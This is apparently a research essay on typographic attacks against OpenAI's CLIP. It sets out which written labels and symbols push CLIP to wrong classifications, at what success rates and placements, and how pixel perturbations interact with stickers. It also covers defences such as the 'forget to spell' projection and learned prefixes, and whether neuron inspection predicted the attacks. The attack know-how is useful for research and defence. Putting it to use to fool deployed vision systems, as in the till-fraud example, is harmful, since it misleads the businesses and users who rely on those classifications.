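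The article's prose gives a higher success rate of 97% for the most successful attacks, which changed about 7% of the pixels. It calls this competitive with earlier results for adversarial patches, although those came from a different model. The figure may come from the zero-shot runs, since none of the four linear-probe rates reaches 97% and Chelsea Voss, who carried out this part of the work, tested the attacks on both linear probes and the zero-shot classifier. The passage doesn't specify the text or the classifier, so it doesn't support quoting 97% as the success rate of "trash" or as a linear-probe result.

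Since a linear probe doesn't use class names, the attacks must work through the image encoder. When adding the word "meow" makes the probe classify a picture as a Siamese cat, the word must have changed the encoder's activations in some of the same ways that a photograph of a Siamese cat does.

The scoring rule affects how to read the lower rates, because it gave equal weight to successes on the roughly 258 of 1,000 images that the model had already misclassified before the attack. Later researchers often leave such images out. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) reuses the eight positions from 2021 but scores only correctly classified images, so every error it counts comes from the attack.

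For "trash" the difference is small. Even if all 258 misclassified images changed to "waste container", about 696 of the 742 correctly classified ones (94%) must have changed too. The dollar signs changed 364 images, so by the same reasoning they fooled the model on between 14% and 49% of the images it had classified correctly.

The rule also counts a success only when the prediction changes to the exact target class. ImageNet has two other kinds of shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead, and several other kinds of cat. If "shark" turned a teapot into a hammerhead, or "meow" turned it into a tabby, the test recorded a failure, even though the text had clearly determined the answer. This may partly explain why those two words did so much worse than "trash", for which ImageNet has fewer close alternatives. The rates therefore measure the chance of producing one chosen wrong answer, and the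 chance of producing any wrong answer could be a good deal higher.

### Where the attack texts came from

Goh and colleagues found their attack texts in two ways. The first was to look through CLIP's neurons by hand for any that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of text. They found the dollar signs through the finance neuron and "trash" through the neuron for waste containers and necklaces, and they found the Siamese cat attack the same way. None of these three texts is the name of its target class, so they are hard to guess from a list of classes, though "trash" is an obvious enough association for a waste container.

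The team's second way of finding attack texts was a brute-force search through the names of all the ImageNet classes, without using neurons. They looked for short names that worked as attacks by themselves, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". So the most famous typographic attack, "iPod", was among the results of a search that needed only the list of names and a way to run the model. How strongly the texts found through neurons support the idea that the researchers predicted the attack depends on what they already knew when they started looking.

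Examining the neurons did not reliably lead to stronger attacks. The texts found this way had the best rate in the table and also the two worst, and "shark", which came from the other method, fell in between. Four results are too few to compare the methods, and both methods selected for texts that worked, so the rates are weak evidence of how well an arbitrary word would do.

Some typographic attacks in 2021 already used text that didn't match the target class, such as "trash", "meow" and dollar signs. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* therefore describes earlier attacks too narrowly when it says they used only matching text. These exceptions matter for defence because a filter that looked for class names in an image would catch "pizza" but miss all three.

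### Naming the colour of a word

The article also compares CLIP's behaviour with the Stroop effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1930s. People are slower and make more mistakes in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, such as "green" printed in red.

Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of this kind and had it choose among colours. According to slides on the article, they used the description "my favorite word, written in the color _____" and filled the blank with each colour in turn. CLIP had a very high error rate. The team points out that a person can take longer over a confusing item, but CLIP can't slow down because it does the same amount of computation for every picture.

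The comparison with people is loose, since people mostly get the colour right in the end. This result is more interesting than the apple one because the description mentions both a word and the colour of its letters, and the written word still interfered. In the apple test, the labels "Granny Smith" and "iPod" were bare class names, and a user could mean either the object or the writing on it.

### Stickers against pixels

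Fort ran the first independent test within days. In *Pixels still beat text*, he tested whether written words would protect an image against the pixel attack he had already used on CLIP. He handwrote class names on paper, saved them as image files, and pasted these stickers onto images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as bird, frog, truck and ship.

He first gave each of the 10,000 test images a sticker with its true class, which raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. The most informative cases are the 1,263 images that CLIP had misclassified without stickers, because there the sticker differed from CLIP's original answer. CLIP switched to the sticker's class every time. Those answers were easier to change than they would have been with a false label, though, because the pictures did show what the stickers named.

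Fort gives examples of the effect of false labels but no overall rate. A sticker reading "bird" made CLIP classify a dog as a bird, and he writes that naming another class typically changes the answer to that class. The effect was only partial in at least one case, a cat with a "truck" sticker, where CLIP still assigned some probability to the cat.

He then ran the pixel attack on images that already had stickers. A sticker with the right name made an image much easier to classify but no harder to attack. Changes too small to notice could still move CLIP's answer to any class he chose, even though the picture and the sticker both indicated a different one. He also alternated the two attacks, adding a "truck" sticker, then altering the pixels towards "dog", then adding another "truck" sticker, and so on. CLIP's answer matched whichever change came last.

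After a discussion with Rohin Shah and Yihui Quek, Fort tried to find out which part of the image the pixel attack was exploiting. In one example, a "deer" sticker had made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and he was trying to change the answer to "automobile". When he allowed changes to every pixel, CLIP answered "automobile" at 98%. When he allowed changes only outside the sticker, it was 96%. When he allowed changes only inside the sticker, the attack was much less effective, and in many cases it failed to change the answer.

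In another such case, the probability of the bird actually shown in the image rose. Fort thinks altering the sticker's pixels made it harder for CLIP to read, which reduced the word's effect on the answer. He suggests the sticker may be harder to attack simply because it is small.

Fort also cut out a "deer" sticker whose pixels he had altered to push CLIP towards "automobile", and pasted it onto new images. CLIP should have answered "deer" if its reading ability were robust, or "automobile" if the pixel changes still worked when moved with the sticker. Both probabilities rose slightly, but CLIP gave the true class of the underlying picture. The altered sticker had lost most of its effect as text, and the alteration worked poorly on images other than the one it was computed for.

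These localisation tests used only a handful of images, so they are suggestive at best. They do show that a written word strongly influences CLIP's image vector, but that a small computed change elsewhere in the picture can outweigh it. Fort thought that a sticker with a class name on it should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense.

### When the text fails

Noever and Miller Noever also published in March 2021, and summed up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". They compared CLIP with ResNeXt on a range of individual pictures, using the ImageNet classes. When they wrote "bee" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP answered "bee" with more than 98% confidence. The label "beetle", which they treat as outside the model's list of classes, also produced "bee". So an attacker doesn't have to use the exact name of a class, since a similar word may work.

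Their failures are more informative than their successes, and fit the slogan less well:

- **Size.** A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence but did not change its answer. Larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did. The wording changed along with the size, so the test doesn't isolate either.
- **Clutter.** "Meat loaf" written on an empty crossword puzzle changed the answer to meat loaf. When other words filled the background, the label had to be much larger to have the same effect.
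- **Colour.** On a picture of a French loaf, black letters changed the answer and red letters did not.
- **Spelling.** CLIP followed some misspelled labels on a picture of a golf ball, but changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough for the picture to decide the answer.
- **Lettering.** When they built the letters of the word "alphabet" out of spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web" and ignored the word.

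The result also depended on the label's wording. CLIP still classified a purse labeled "bag" as a purse, but labels naming specific kinds of bag, such as "sleeping bag" or "punching bag", changed the classification. A plausible reason is that "bag" matches "purse" about as well as it matches the other bags on the list, so it doesn't raise any of their scores above the score for "purse".

Each of these results comes from one or two pictures, too few to measure how often a given change defeats the attack. But they show that CLIP sometimes classifies an image by what it depicts even when a person could easily read the words on it. Goh and colleagues used the same lettering and positions throughout their automated test, and a different size or colour might have given quite different success rates.

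## Whether CLIP is mistaken about the picture

In announcing the neuron study, OpenAI wrote that written words could "fool the model into making absurd classifications". The argument behind that wording is that the right answer for a photograph of an apple with a note reading "iPod" is the apple, but CLIP answers "iPod", so CLIP takes the apple for an iPod. Nobody disputes which answer CLIP gave, but early readers questioned whether the apple is the only right answer, and whether a wrong answer shows what CLIP represents.

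### A forced choice among class names

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised both doubts in March 2021 in his weekly Alignment Newsletter. He found the attack interesting but disliked OpenAI's description of it, which implied that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. In the test, CLIP has to complete a caption such as "an image of" with one of ImageNet's class names. No class covers a Granny Smith with a piece of paper labeled "iPod" on it. CLIP could represent the picture correctly and still have to choose between "Granny Smith" and "iPod". Shah therefore cautioned against saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod".

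He offered this as a possibility. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that it had "already been solved" and that these were attacks only in a very generous sense of the word. In *March 2021 News* (2021), his newsletter, he put "attacks" in quotation marks. He thought CLIP deserved credit for reading the label and matching it to a class name, and he blamed the class names for the trouble. CLIP's developers had pointed out that a class name on its own can be ambiguous. "Crane" could mean the bird or the machine, and "boxer", a class in one dataset of pets, could mean the dog or the athlete. "iPod" is ambiguous in another way, since it can describe a picture of the device or a picture with that word in it. Philosophers call this the difference between using a word and mentioning it.

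Branwen linked to two informal experiments, a Twitter thread and a short video by Yannic Kilcher. Both kept the picture and the model the same and changed only the list of descriptions. The thread's author reasoned that people would naturally caption a picture of an apple with a large "iPod" label as "iPod", so they wrote descriptions that distinguished a thing from its written name. After some trial and error, one set of descriptions restored the right answers on a small number of pictures with ViT-B/32, a CLIP model whose image encoder is a transformer.

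Shah told his readers that this showed CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it, which is more than the experiments support. The thread's author admitted that the descriptions failed on some of OpenAI's own examples, and wondered whether they were overfitted to a few kinds of case, such as paintings, text and symbols. The author had also tried several wordings and kept the one that worked.

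A match with a longer caption, such as "an apple with a label saying iPod", shows only that the image vector contains some information about the apple. According to *When are Lemons Purple?*, models like CLIP tend to treat their input as a bag of concepts, without keeping track of which concept goes with which. For such a model, the longer caption would beat "an iPod" simply because it mentions both things in the picture, and "an iPod with a label saying apple" might score just as well. To show that CLIP represents which thing is the fruit and which is the writing, someone would have to include both longer captions and see which scores higher.

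### A classifier with no caption

An ambiguous caption can't explain why the attack also worked on the linear probes that Goh and colleagues tested, because a probe doesn't use captions. It learns the class "waste container" from what the training photographs of that class have in common, and the word "trash" still changed its prediction to that class.

Branwen's explanation doesn't cover every attack text, even in the zero-shot case. The difference between use and mention accounts for "iPod", because the class name itself is on the paper, but not for the dog that CLIP classified as a piggy bank. Dollar signs don't mention piggy banks, and a person captioning that picture by its writing wouldn't write "piggy bank".

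The probe doesn't resolve another part of Shah's objection, however. It too has to pick one class out of 1,000, and its training photographs presumably contained few written labels that contradicted the object, so training probably did little to teach it to discount writing. Its failures show that written words push the image encoder's output towards the wrong class, but that output may still contain information about the object.

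Three claims therefore need separate evidence: CLIP's image vector represents both the object and the word, the rule for turning the vector into an answer favours the word, and the answer is wrong for someone's purpose.

### What the image vector holds

Some published results suggest that CLIP's image vector still contains information about the object. For the meerkat with "iPod" written across it, the five classes ranked after "iPod" were weasel, remote control, hamster, meerkat and mongoose. The four small mammals had probabilities of 0.5% or lower, but they ranked above nearly a thousand other classes, which would be unlikely if the vector contained only the word.

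Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, wrote random words on ImageNet pictures and used CLIP's vectors for those pictures to search among roughly 20,000 candidates. When the word was a real one, the search found the same picture without the word about 90% of the time and the written word, encoded as text, about 63% of the time. So one vector usually contains enough information to recover the scene and often enough to recover the writing.

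CLIP's representations of a printed word and of the thing it names overlap, though. When Materzyńska and colleagues left out the text encoder and matched photographs to images of printed class names, CLIP was right for 10.58% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. An image of the word "playground" therefore tends to lie nearer to photographs of playgrounds than it would by chance. This overlap is why a probe trained only on photographs can respond to text. But CLIP also matched images of random letter strings to the same strings typed as text, with 62% accuracy among 20,000 candidates. Such strings have no meaning, so part of CLIP's reading must depend on spelling alone.

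As a simplification, one can write the image vector as a sum of an object part $o$ and a word part $w$. Dividing by the vector's length doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the score for a description $t$ depends on

$$u\cdot t\approx o\cdot t+w\cdot t$$

If this picture is roughly right, some transformation should remove $w$ and leave $o$. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ to do so, with a loss of the form

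$$L=L_{\text{visual}}-L_{\text{written}}+\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{T}\rVert$$

The visual loss is low when a picture with a word on it is close to the same picture without the word and to its true class label. The written loss is low when the picture is close to the word. This loss is subtracted, so training pushes the picture and the word apart. The last term keeps the rows of $W$ at right angles to each other, so that $W$ can do little more than rotate the space and drop some of its dimensions. Removing this term lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 50.37% to 12.89%.

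The resulting "forget to spell" projection keeps 256 of CLIP's 512 dimensions. With it, a search for the written word succeeded 0.18% of the time, and a search for the original picture succeeded 98% of the time. The team then photographed 20 objects with false labels, 180 images in all. CLIP identified the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and the projected version did so in 77.2%. Since the projection uses only CLIP's finished vector, that vector must have contained information about the object in many of the cases where CLIP chose the false label.

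Later measurements don't bear out Materzyńska and colleagues' description of the separation as clean. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, ran the same projection on ten ordinary image datasets and found that average accuracy dropped from 61.55% to 49.50%. Adding false text by computer lowered plain CLIP's accuracy on these datasets by 27 percentage points and the projected version's by 12, so the projection did reduce the effect of writing. But it also discarded information unrelated to reading. Accuracy on pet breeds fell from 87.35% to 75.01%, though pets rarely have writing on them.

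### The rule that picks the word

If the object is in the vector, the word's advantage comes from the comparison with the descriptions, and partly from the descriptions themselves. Materzyńska and colleagues used CLIP to steer an image generator, which adjusts a picture until CLIP's vector for it matches the vector for a given text. For the prompt "peas", the generator produced both peas and letters spelling "peas". CLIP's vector for a class name evidently matches both the thing and its written name, so in the formula above both $o\cdot t$ and $w\cdot t$ can raise its score. This is good evidence for the ambiguity that Branwen described. When the team used the "forget to spell" projection instead, the pictures kept the concept and mostly lost the letters, though some text-like texture remained.

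Changing the descriptions alone can correct many of CLIP's answers. Azuma and Matsui left CLIP's image vectors unchanged and placed a learned token before each class name, which raised accuracy on photographs of mislabelled objects from 46.82% to 64.52%. This is a far better test than the 2021 thread because it used more than a thousand photographs, and it supports a more moderate conclusion, since about a third of the answers were still wrong.

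Changing only the image side also helps. *Dyslexify* locates the attention heads, the transformer components that move information between parts of the input, that carry writing into CLIP's image vector. Switching them off improved accuracy on images with added text by up to 22.06%. The errors therefore depend on both the image vector and the wording of the descriptions. CLIP chooses the written word over the object when the word's part of the vector is large and the description also responds to it, and reducing either one can make CLIP choose the object again.

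### The Stroop effect

Goh and colleagues' comparison with the Stroop effect is relevant to the same dispute. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Simply Psychology's *Stroop Effect* attributes this to reading being automatic and interfering with naming the colour.

When someone says "red" in this test, a psychologist concludes that two answers competed and the person gave the wrong one, not that the person believes the ink is red. If CLIP's errors were of this kind, it would be misleading to say that CLIP is mistaken about the picture, and Shah would be right.

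People taking the Stroop test are credited with knowing the right colour because they slow down and then usually name it. The comparison with CLIP breaks down here because CLIP produces only one ranking, with no delay to measure and no corrected answer to wait for. Evidence that the word and the object compete inside CLIP has to come from the runner-up classes or from a projection like the one Materzyńska and colleagues trained.

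The Stroop test also casts doubt on the idea that better wording solves the problem. Goh and colleagues used descriptions containing the words "written in the color", which a person could hardly misunderstand, and CLIP still made many errors. This would be explained if CLIP treats a picture as a bag of concepts. The word "green" in red ink would then give the picture both colours, and "written in the color" would help only a model that can tie the colour to the ink.

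Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, repeated the test exhaustively. CLIP correctly named the colours of coloured shapes and patches, but when text was present it tended to follow the text. They also found that CLIP rarely answers "white", "gray" or "black" even when it should, so some errors in a Stroop test that includes those colours would have nothing to do with reading.

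Chat models that accept images can receive the instruction in full sentences, which removes more of the ambiguity. heise online's *Stroop effect* reports on a US team that gave the test to five chat models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. With mismatched colours, the models were right on lists of a few words, but their error rate rose sharply as the lists grew longer. Their success on short lists means that they could detect the ink colour and follow the instruction. So explicit instructions help, but the written word can interfere again when the task gets longer. Unlike CLIP, these models write their answers one word after another, and a long list may cause difficulties that a single CLIP comparison does not.

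### An error for whom

Whether "iPod" is a wrong answer depends on what the user wanted to know. ImageNet's labels name objects, so by that standard the answers Goh and colleagues counted as errors were errors. CLIP was trained to a different standard, picking the text that accompanied a picture on the internet, and someone who posted a photograph of an apple with a label reading "iPod" taped to it would be unlikely to caption it only "Granny Smith".

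Fort's view that a sticker is not an adversarial attack in the traditional sense rests on similar reasoning. A pixel attack leaves the picture looking the same to a person, so everyone agrees that the right answer has not changed, whereas a legible note visibly changes what is in the picture. His stickers with the correct class names had also raised CLIP's accuracy. Sensitivity to writing is therefore useful when labels are accurate, which makes it hard to call a defect in itself.

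Still, someone who relies on CLIP's answer may reasonably call it an error. Suppose a shop uses CLIP to recognise fruit at its self-service tills. A customer who sticks the name of a cheaper fruit on a mango pays too little, and the shop loses money even if a suitable projection could have found the mango in the image vector. The shop could add a description for each fruit's written name, such as "a label with the word banana on it", which would double the length of the list. That might catch the banana label, but it would help less against text that names no fruit and still pushes the vector towards one, as the dollar signs did with the piggy bank.

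## Whether the attack was predicted from the neurons

To anyone who knows about CLIP's finance neuron, it seems natural that adding dollar signs to an image of a dog makes the model label it a piggy bank. That is weak evidence that anyone predicted the result, because people can make sense of almost any result once they know it. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1840s about whether it matters that a theory predicted a result or only explained it afterwards. We can use their arguments to test the claim that someone predicted the attack from CLIP's neurons.

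### Prediction and accommodation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early philosophers of science called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. William Whewell defended predictivism, the view that predictions support a theory more strongly, on the ground that nobody could predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that predictions look impressive because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis more credible. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds no credibility.

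In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, yet most people would trust only the second person's prediction of the last toss. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in $6\times10^{29}$ attempts, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

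Successfully predicting the attack from CLIP's neurons would be evidence that examining neurons is a reliable way to find out how a network will behave. The prediction isn't needed to establish that labels mislead CLIP, since anyone with a pen can check that.

Defining prediction by date alone makes the strength of the evidence depend on when it happened to be found. Another criterion is use-novelty, which evidence has if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Astronomers already knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit when Einstein worked out general relativity, but on one well-known account he did not use it to build the theory, so it still counts as a novel success. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, the philosopher John Worrall, who did much to develop the idea, explicitly denies that the order in which theory and evidence appeared affects how well the evidence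 confirms the theory.

Worrall's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is the theory that light is a wave. This theory doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands that the lamp produces behind two slits. Her calculation assumes that light is a wave, so the pattern doesn't support that assumption. The pattern supports the more detailed theory, which includes the wavelength, only if she has separate evidence that light is a wave.

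An advance prediction about CLIP is a statement of what the model will do, made before anyone observes the behaviour and not built from the observation. Accommodation means fitting an explanation to behaviour that is already known. Worrall rejects the condition about time, but this report keeps it for two reasons. First, he is concerned with how strongly evidence supports a theory, whereas someone deciding whether to rely on CLIP also wants a warning, which is useful only beforehand. Second, the date helps show whether a hypothesis was built from the observation, since outsiders can't see what went into it and a theorist who already knows a result may shape her theory to fit it without noticing.

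Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is bad practice only when researchers fail to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents in the data along with the real pattern. *Model-Selection Theory* (2018) also criticises as too crude the common rule that data used to build a model can't help to confirm it. An explanation constructed after the fact may well be correct, but it can't show that its author could have forecast the result.

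### Tests for a claim of prediction

Five conditions for saying that a result was predicted from neurons follow from this debate. Someone must have stated the prediction before the observation. The prediction must have come from the neurons. People who had never looked at a neuron must not have had equally good reason to expect the result. The prediction must be specific enough to be proved wrong. Finally, the researchers must report their failed attempts as well as their successful ones.

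The condition about other reasons goes back to Karl Popper, who wanted theories to make risky predictions, which people would not have expected without the theory. Alan Musgrave put it in terms of competitors: a result is a novel prediction of a theory if it doesn't also follow from the best available rival. Bayes' rule shows why the rival matters. Suppose that on one account, $N$, written words sway CLIP through neurons that also respond to the pictured thing, and that on a simpler account, $M$, CLIP recognises the written word and matches it to the class of the same name. An observed result $E$ changes the odds between them as follows:

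$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid M)}\cdot\frac{P(N)}{P(M)}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. If the "iPod" label has an 80% chance of working under both accounts, the ratio of those chances is 1, so the label's success leaves the odds of the neuron account over the simpler one unchanged. If dollar signs have a 40% chance of producing "piggy bank" under the neuron account and a 5% chance under the simpler one, a success multiplies those odds by 8.

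Popper also insisted that a scientific theory has to risk being wrong. Deborah Mayo made this idea more exact: a hypothesis passes a severe test if it passes a test it would probably have failed had it been false. OpenAI's post about the neuron study suggests that attacks on CLIP might also take a less conspicuous form, but it doesn't describe a result that would count against this, so the forecast could hardly fail.

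Mayo also explains why failures need reporting. She discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. But the researchers made so many comparisons that some correlations were likely to appear by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

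Unreported failures would weaken the evidence that examining neurons is a good way to find attacks, but not the evidence that the reported attacks work. A text that changes how CLIP classifies hundreds of images out of 1,000 is not a fluke, however many other texts the researchers tried first. If examining neurons suggested three texts and all three worked, it is an excellent way to find attacks, but if it suggested 60 and three worked, someone guessing from the class names might have done as well.

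### What people knew about CLIP's reading

People had a reason to expect that written labels would affect CLIP even without looking at its neurons, because OpenAI had already reported that CLIP could read. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues write that they noticed a primitive ability to read early in CLIP's development, and that it seemed to improve steadily throughout the project. They measured this ability on five datasets. Some contain only characters or words, and others require a model to use what the text means.

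| Dataset | Material | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | 51.0% | not reported |
| IIIT5K | Photographs cropped to a single word | 90.0% | not reported |
| Hateful Memes | Memes to sort into hateful and harmless | 63.3 | 77.3 |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentences, rendered as images, to sort into positive and negative | 67.9% | 80.5% |

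Hateful Memes scores are on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The others are accuracies, and chance on SST-2 is about 50%.

The IIIT5K result is most relevant to the iPod label. In the zero-shot test, CLIP compares a photograph of a word with candidate words supplied as text and picks the closest. It was right nine times out of ten, so the image vector for a photograph of a word usually lies close to the text vector for the same word. Anyone who knew this and how zero-shot classification works could have predicted that a picture showing only the word "iPod" would probably be classified as an iPod. They would still not have known whether a word that filled only part of a picture could outweigh the object behind it.

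The SST-2 result is relevant to attack texts that don't name their target class. The researchers turned sentences from film reviews into images of black text on white, and a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder classified them as positive or negative with 80.5% accuracy. The best of 56 other image models reached 59.0%. A simple language baseline, which used word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens, reached 80% on the text itself. So CLIP's image encoder captured much of the words' meaning, and this result was public before the neuron article appeared.

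CLIP's benchmark scores gave less reason to expect the attack to work with handwritten labels than with typed ones. Its zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits was lower than the 92.5% that logistic regression achieves on the raw pixels, which Radford and colleagues call one of the simplest possible baselines. They also suspected that CLIP had trouble with repeated characters and with blurry, low-resolution pictures. The rendered-word test on neurons did not show whether handwriting would work either, because it used computer-generated images of words.

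Radford and colleagues treat reading as an ability and measure how well CLIP reads. When they discuss the results, they don't consider whether a written word could make CLIP misidentify the object it is attached to.

### The published record

OpenAI announced CLIP and released the paper about it together in January 2021. Fort published his pixel attacks about a week later, and a revised version of the CLIP paper came out in late February. Goh and colleagues' article is dated 4 March 2021, and OpenAI's post about it came out at about the same time. The idea that a written label could change CLIP's answer became public together with the experiments that showed it. No known dated statement of the idea predates the first experiment.

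Publication dates are weak evidence of the order in which people inside OpenAI learned these things. People there noticed early in CLIP's development, well before January, that it could read. The neuron research may also have started before then. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the host introduces Olah, who co-wrote the neuron study, as having led OpenAI's interpretability team until the previous December. Radford and Goh co-wrote both papers, and Radford advised Goh on the neuron project every week.

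After describing many neurons that respond to a concept in both pictures and writing, Goh and colleagues introduce the attacks in the neuron article by writing, "Given how strongly these neurons react to text, we wonder" whether handwriting alone could serve as an adversarial attack. They then say that they mislabelled several common objects "to test this hypothesis". If this is how things happened, it comes close to an advance prediction, since their idea came from the neurons, could have been wrong, and was supported by an experiment. However, they only asked whether such an attack might work, and did not predict which labels would work or how often.

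The author contribution notes at the end of the article give a somewhat different history from the main text. According to these notes, Radford was the first to observe that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks as a promising line of research "upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images". Voss then investigated them with linear probes and the zero-shot classifier and confirmed that they were real. Voss also proposed looking for attacks "in the wild", OpenAI's phrase for photographs of handwritten labels, and found some.

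The article begins with the photographs of mislabelled objects and then introduces the automated test as a way to get better numbers, but the notes mention the photographed attacks after the work with probes. More importantly, according to the notes, Voss investigated how neurons respond to rendered dictionary words after finishing the work on attacks. So at least part of the evidence that the neurons react strongly to text came after the attacks that this reaction supposedly suggested. The team must have had some evidence earlier, because two of its members found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. There is no record of how much they knew when Radford made his proposal.

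Whether the attack was predicted from the neurons depends largely on what "the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images" refers to. Someone may have noticed this in CLIP's behaviour, for instance by seeing it sort pictures according to the signs or captions in them. The team would then have already observed the effect when Radford proposed the attacks, which deliberately used it. Alternatively, someone may have seen that the classifier gave weight to neurons that respond to writing and predicted from this that adding writing would change the answer. The notes are consistent with either version or a mixture of the two, which the weekly meetings between Radford and Goh make plausible. The first version seems somewhat more likely, because the notes link Radford's proposal to a discovery about how CLIP classifies images without mentioning neurons there, and the CLIP paper describes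 reading as something its developers noticed while working with the model.

The idea that the neurons predicted the attack combines four claims, each with different evidence: that labels will change CLIP's answers, that particular texts will do so even if they don't name a class, that the attacks will succeed at a certain rate, and that only certain models are vulnerable.

### That labels will change CLIP's answers

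The general claim depends least on the neurons, because CLIP's ability to read was already a good reason to expect it. Within days of the announcement, Fort called the effect "in retrospect predictable (alas!)". He had just shown that CLIP read his handwritten stickers correctly on all 10,000 images.

Fort's "in retrospect" matters, though, because a result can follow from what people know without anyone noticing. In January, he had fooled CLIP by altering pixels, and by his own account, OpenAI's post got him thinking about stickers. OpenAI had listed reading among CLIP's skills since January, so anyone could have tried a label. Yet Fort, who had both the interest and the expertise, did not publish a label attack until after OpenAI had.

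A result passes Musgrave's test only if the rival account could not have predicted it, whether or not anyone made the prediction at the time. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read could have predicted the effect of labels. Neither the reading scores nor the neurons were enough to show that labels would change CLIP's classifications, but both gave reason to try the experiment.

The iPod label, the most famous case, is an even weaker example of prediction from neurons. The team found it by searching through the ImageNet class names. That search establishes that "iPod" works, just as averaging a class's test scores establishes the average, which is Mayo's example of a claim that data can both produce and firmly support. But the search involved no forecast that "iPod" would succeed where other names would fail. The researchers read the successful names off the results, like the wavelength of sodium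 light in Worrall's account, so the list adds little support to the theory about neurons that was supposed to explain it.

### That texts other than class names will work

The neurons contributed most clearly here, as the source of "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, which the team then tested on CLIP's classifications. The link between dollar signs and piggy banks came from what activates the finance neuron, and the attack tested the effect on CLIP's answer. As far as the article shows, the team did not use the results to choose the text, so the successes are use-novel. The predictions were also specific, since each named a text and a class, and each could have failed.

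It is harder to say that nobody would have expected these results without the neurons. The simpler account $M$, on which CLIP matches a written word to a class of the same name, doesn't explain them. But the SST-2 result had already suggested that CLIP's image encoder picks up some of what words mean, and a person who knew this might have tried words associated with a class. Many people would think of "trash" for a waste container or "meow" for a cat. Dollar signs on a dog are less obvious, though someone thinking about piggy banks would quickly think of money.

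The least obvious of the three texts, and the one that drew most on the neurons, was also the least effective. Three texts are too few to establish a pattern.

Goh and colleagues could have measured how much the neurons helped by asking one group of people to choose texts and target classes from the neuron records, asking another to choose them from the list of class names alone, and scoring both groups' choices with the automated test. The article includes no such comparison. It also doesn't report how many neurons the team considered, how many texts it tried based on them, or which of these failed. The table includes a text with a success rate of only 36.4%, which suggests that the team did not publish only its most impressive results, but we don't know how many texts did worse.

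The neurons also supported some predictions that a person would not have made from the class names. If the attack works largely through the neuron that responds to both waste containers and necklaces, writing "trash" on a picture should also raise the score for "necklace". A larger rise for "necklace" than for comparable classes would have been much stronger evidence for the neuron's role than the success of "trash" in making CLIP choose "waste container". Similarly, the finance neuron responds to "price" and "cheap", so these words should also have pushed pictures towards "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues report results only for the texts and target classes in their table and a few examples.

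### That the attacks will succeed a certain share of the time

Nobody appears to have forecast the success rates. Goh and colleagues measured them but do not compare them with any earlier estimate. The neurons also do not seem to have given a good idea of which texts would work best, since the three texts found through them had success rates ranging from 36.4% to 95.4%.

The team could have made a rough forecast with the tools in the article. It knew how strongly rendered words activated the neurons, and it had a linear probe with readable weights. From these it could have calculated how much each text should raise the score of its target class, ranked the texts by that increase, and compared the ranking with the success rates. This would have tested whether the neurons explain the strength of an attack as well as its direction. The forecast might have failed for reasons unrelated to the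 basic idea, such as the weight that attention pooling gives to a word in a cluttered picture, but that would also have been useful to know.

The difference between direction and strength matters in practice. If a shop is deciding whether to use CLIP at its tills, a warning that labels may affect the answer is enough reason to run a test. To decide whether the risk is tolerable, the shop also needs to know roughly how often a label changes the answer, and the team did not get that estimate from the neurons.

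### That only models with multimodal neurons are vulnerable

Goh and colleagues also write that typographic attacks "only work for models with multimodal neurons". This is the boldest of the four claims, and the only one clearly made before most of the relevant evidence. It would be false if someone found a model that written labels mislead and showed that it had no neurons that respond to a concept both in pictures and in writing.

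A serious alternative to the multimodal-neuron explanation is that the attacks work on any model that can read text in images and uses what it reads in its answer. For most models, both explanations predict the same result. An older classifier trained only on photographs can't read and has no multimodal neurons of this kind, so its resistance supports both equally. Distinguishing them would require a model that reads and lets the text affect its answers but doesn't combine words and things in single neurons. CLIP recognises San Francisco without having a neuron for it, which suggests that such a model could exist. A network might represent most of its concepts as directions across many neurons and still confuse a word with the thing it names.

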